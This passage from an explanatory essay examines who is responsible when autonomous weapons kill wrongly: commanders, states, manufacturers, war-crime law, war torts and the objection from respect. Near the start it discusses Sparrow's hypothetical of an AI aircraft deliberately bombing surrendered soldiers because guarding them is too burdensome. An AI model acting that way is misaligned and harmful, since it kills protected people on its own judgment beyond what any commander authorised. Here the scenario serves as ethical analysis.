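5. Nobody can therefore answer for the killing, so it is wrong to use the weapon.

Sparrow imagines an aircraft whose AI bombs soldiers who have surrendered. It does so deliberately, not through a targeting error, perhaps because it calculates that guarding them would be too great a burden. If a weapon is autonomous only in the sense that it sometimes kills the wrong people unpredictably, he accepts that its commander may be responsible, as a commander is for stray shells from long-range artillery. He accepts that accidents happen in war, and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

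The argument therefore hardly applies to a drone with a cracked lens, or to one that only compares pictures with a target profile. It would apply better to a weapon controlled by a general AI model that could make its own plans.

Most replies concern the commander. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but too young to blame, but Simpson and Müller think this comparison supports holding the commander responsible. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and armed them, and Kony is plainly responsible for the killings they committed. Adults who give weapons to children are at least negligent, because children aren't competent to use them. An officer who launches a machine that isn't competent to choose targets is responsible for the same reason.

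This reply is convincing, but it doesn't cover an officer who took every reasonable precaution. Simpson and Müller accept that nobody may be to blame in that case. They compare it to the collapse of a bridge that engineers built to a proper standard. An engineer or inspector is probably at fault if the bridge collapses under a load it should have carried, but perhaps nobody is at fault if a once-in-300-years flood brings it down.

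This can excuse people only if someone has set a proper standard, and the US directive sets no maximum failure rate. Simpson and Müller argue that public authorities have a duty to regulate these weapons and share the blame for unjust killings if they don't.

Others look for someone who can take responsibility even without being at fault. Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* divides it along the military chain of command. Champagne and Tonkens's *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* suggests that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. This would be fairer than blaming an officer who never agreed to it. But a general who volunteers may not have caused the death, and the victim's family may still want to know who did. According to Hepworth and colleagues, responsibility and accountability already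 come with command in Australian military doctrine.

Blame may also fall on the wrong person. Bo cites research on air accidents which found that pilots continued to get the blame even as automatic systems took over more of the flying. A drone operator who had two seconds to notice an error could easily be blamed in the same way.

Kinney's death raises none of these difficulties. Whatever went wrong inside ED-209, Jones was grossly negligent because he had live ammunition brought into a boardroom and had a man point a pistol at an armed robot.

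### Why a malfunction is rarely a war crime

Negligence may be enough for moral blame, but it is usually not enough for a war crime. Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, explains that a person must act wilfully to commit a war crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge. The accused must have meant to cause the result or known that it would happen "in the ordinary course of events". Some other courts have also accepted recklessness, which means knowingly taking the risk of a bad result, but forgetting to check something usually meets neither standard.

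A programmer who deliberately sets a drone to hunt civilians is a war criminal. An officer who releases a drone in a city, knowing that it can't tell civilians from fighters, could also face prosecution. But an officer whose well-tested drone crashes into a house because its steering failed has almost certainly not committed a war crime.

An officer who knows that one attack in 1,000 goes wrong is harder to classify. Before 5,000 launches, the officer can be more than 99 per cent sure that at least one will go wrong. But Castellanos-Jankiewicz notes that international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, and the risk in each attack is only 1 in 1,000. An army can therefore be almost certain that it will kill the wrong people without anyone having the knowledge that a conviction requires.

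Commanders can also be criminally responsible for their subordinates' crimes. *Mind the Gap* (Human Rights Watch, 2015) explains that this requires that the commander knew or should have known about a subordinate's crime and failed to prevent or punish it. A robot has no criminal intent, so it can't commit the underlying crime. Crootof adds that a commander can't punish a robot and would struggle to prevent an action nobody could foresee.

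More recent work disagrees about how much this matters. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) argues that intent, knowledge or recklessness is especially hard to prove when the cause was a misread sensor or a technical malfunction. The law professor Kevin Jon Heller, whose view Bo reports, replies that this problem isn't new, because a soldier who fires a normally reliable cruise missile isn't a criminal either if it malfunctions and kills civilians. He thinks autonomous weapons are a problem only if they widen the existing gap.

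Bo answers that a gap should not be accepted just because it already exists, since people can use the word "mistake" to hide failures in how an army chooses its targets. Bo expects criminal law to pay more attention to who could foresee the risk, and to treat a failure to supervise or stop a weapon as a possible crime. When Bo wrote in May 2025, no court had tried anyone for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon.

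Crootof opposes making negligence a war crime because fatal accidents are so common in war that nearly every commander would be guilty, and prosecutions would look political. National law can fill part of the gap. American military law, for example, already punishes soldiers whose culpable negligence kills someone.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz gives the drone strike in Zaporizhzhia as an example of the gap. The operators had chosen propane tanks as a category of target, not the three people who died. But a prosecutor could start with the order to attack a petrol station in a city, since the guidance failure doesn't excuse that order.

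### War torts

A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. Crootof proposes that states recognise "war torts", which are serious violations of the laws of war for which a state would be liable whether or not anyone committed a crime. Tort law developed in the nineteenth century partly because industrial machines were injuring strangers by accident, and Crootof thinks autonomous weapons create a similar need for war torts. The state decides which weapons to buy and how to use them, and it can afford to pay compensation.

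In 1998 an American military aircraft on a training flight cut the cable of a cable car in Italy, and 20 people died. Senator Charles Robb urged the United States to compensate the victims' families. He argued that the United States was clearly responsible, even though people might never know which individual act had caused the accident.

War torts suit malfunctions much better than criminal law does, because victims wouldn't have to prove what anyone was thinking. However, if a crew took every precaution and a steering fin stuck, perhaps nobody violated the laws of war, in which case there would be no war tort. Crootof also argues for strict liability, under which a state would have to pay even if it wasn't at fault. This could cover the stuck fin. But it would then be hard to explain why a family should get compensation for a faulty drone and not for a faulty ordinary missile, so the simplest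 answer is to compensate families in both cases.

Liability will make states more careful only if it is expensive enough. In Iraq, American condolence payments were usually no more than $2,500 for a death. At that rate, a mistaken attack that killed ten people would cost $25,000, far less than many missiles cost.

Victims would also need a court or commission that could make a state pay. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) takes the Eritrea Ethiopia Claims Commission and its treatment of landmines as a model. The Commission is a useful precedent because it held Eritrea liable for the bombs near the Ayder school without finding that anyone had aimed at the school. But it existed only because both countries had agreed to it when they made peace. In 2009 it awarded Ethiopia about $174 million and Eritrea about $164 million, and neither government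 is known to have paid.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants the companies that build these weapons to be liable too. This would give them a reason to look for faults and report them. But an American supplier now needs the government's approval to switch off its own faulty weapons. If the government refuses, it should be liable for the deaths that follow.

### When the weapon works perfectly

Some people would object to autonomous weapons even if they never malfunctioned and someone always took responsibility. *Robots and respect* (Sparrow, 2016) discusses the idea that using robots to kill people fails to respect them. On this view, an enemy is a person even in war, and the decision to kill him should be made by another person. A machine can't treat him as a person, because it only compares sensor readings with a target profile.

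*Autonomous Killer Drones* reaches a similar conclusion by a different route, starting from the principle that only beings capable of responsibility should make morally significant choices. Drones seem to lack this capability, so people shouldn't leave decisions about life and death to them.

Neither argument depends on how often the weapon makes mistakes, so better engineering doesn't answer them. If engineers reduce the rate of wrong attacks from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, fewer civilians will die, but a machine will still choose whom it kills. The drones near Chasiv Yar apparently did what their maker expected, and that objection applies fully to the soldiers they killed.

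One reply is that people already kill in war without considering each victim. A gun crew that shells a trench doesn't know who is in it. If the objection applies to the shelling too, it applies to much of modern war. To single out autonomous weapons, supporters of the objection have to claim that the robot itself is the killer and not just a complicated tool, and Sparrow recognises that the objection depends on this. If the robot is only a tool, the commander does the killing, and can show respect or contempt for the enemy in how they choose the area, time and target profile.

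Another reply is that potential victims might prefer the machine, because a soldier who wants to surrender may be safer with a reliable robot than with a frightened teenager. This is a serious point, but a lower risk doesn't answer every objection to how a decision is made. A defendant might reasonably refuse trial by computer even if computers convicted fewer innocent people than judges did.

The objection from respect could be met only if a person decided on each human target, or if armies limited autonomous weapons to objects such as missiles and radars, though people may be in or near those objects. Making ED-209 more reliable would do neither. If it had worked perfectly and Kinney had really refused to drop his gun, it would still have killed him at the end of the count without anyone deciding, at that moment, that he had to die. If a welded switch had set off the guns instead, his death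 would have been more like an industrial accident, because the robot wouldn't have selected him as a target. The objection is therefore weaker when a weapon simply breaks down than when it works as intended.
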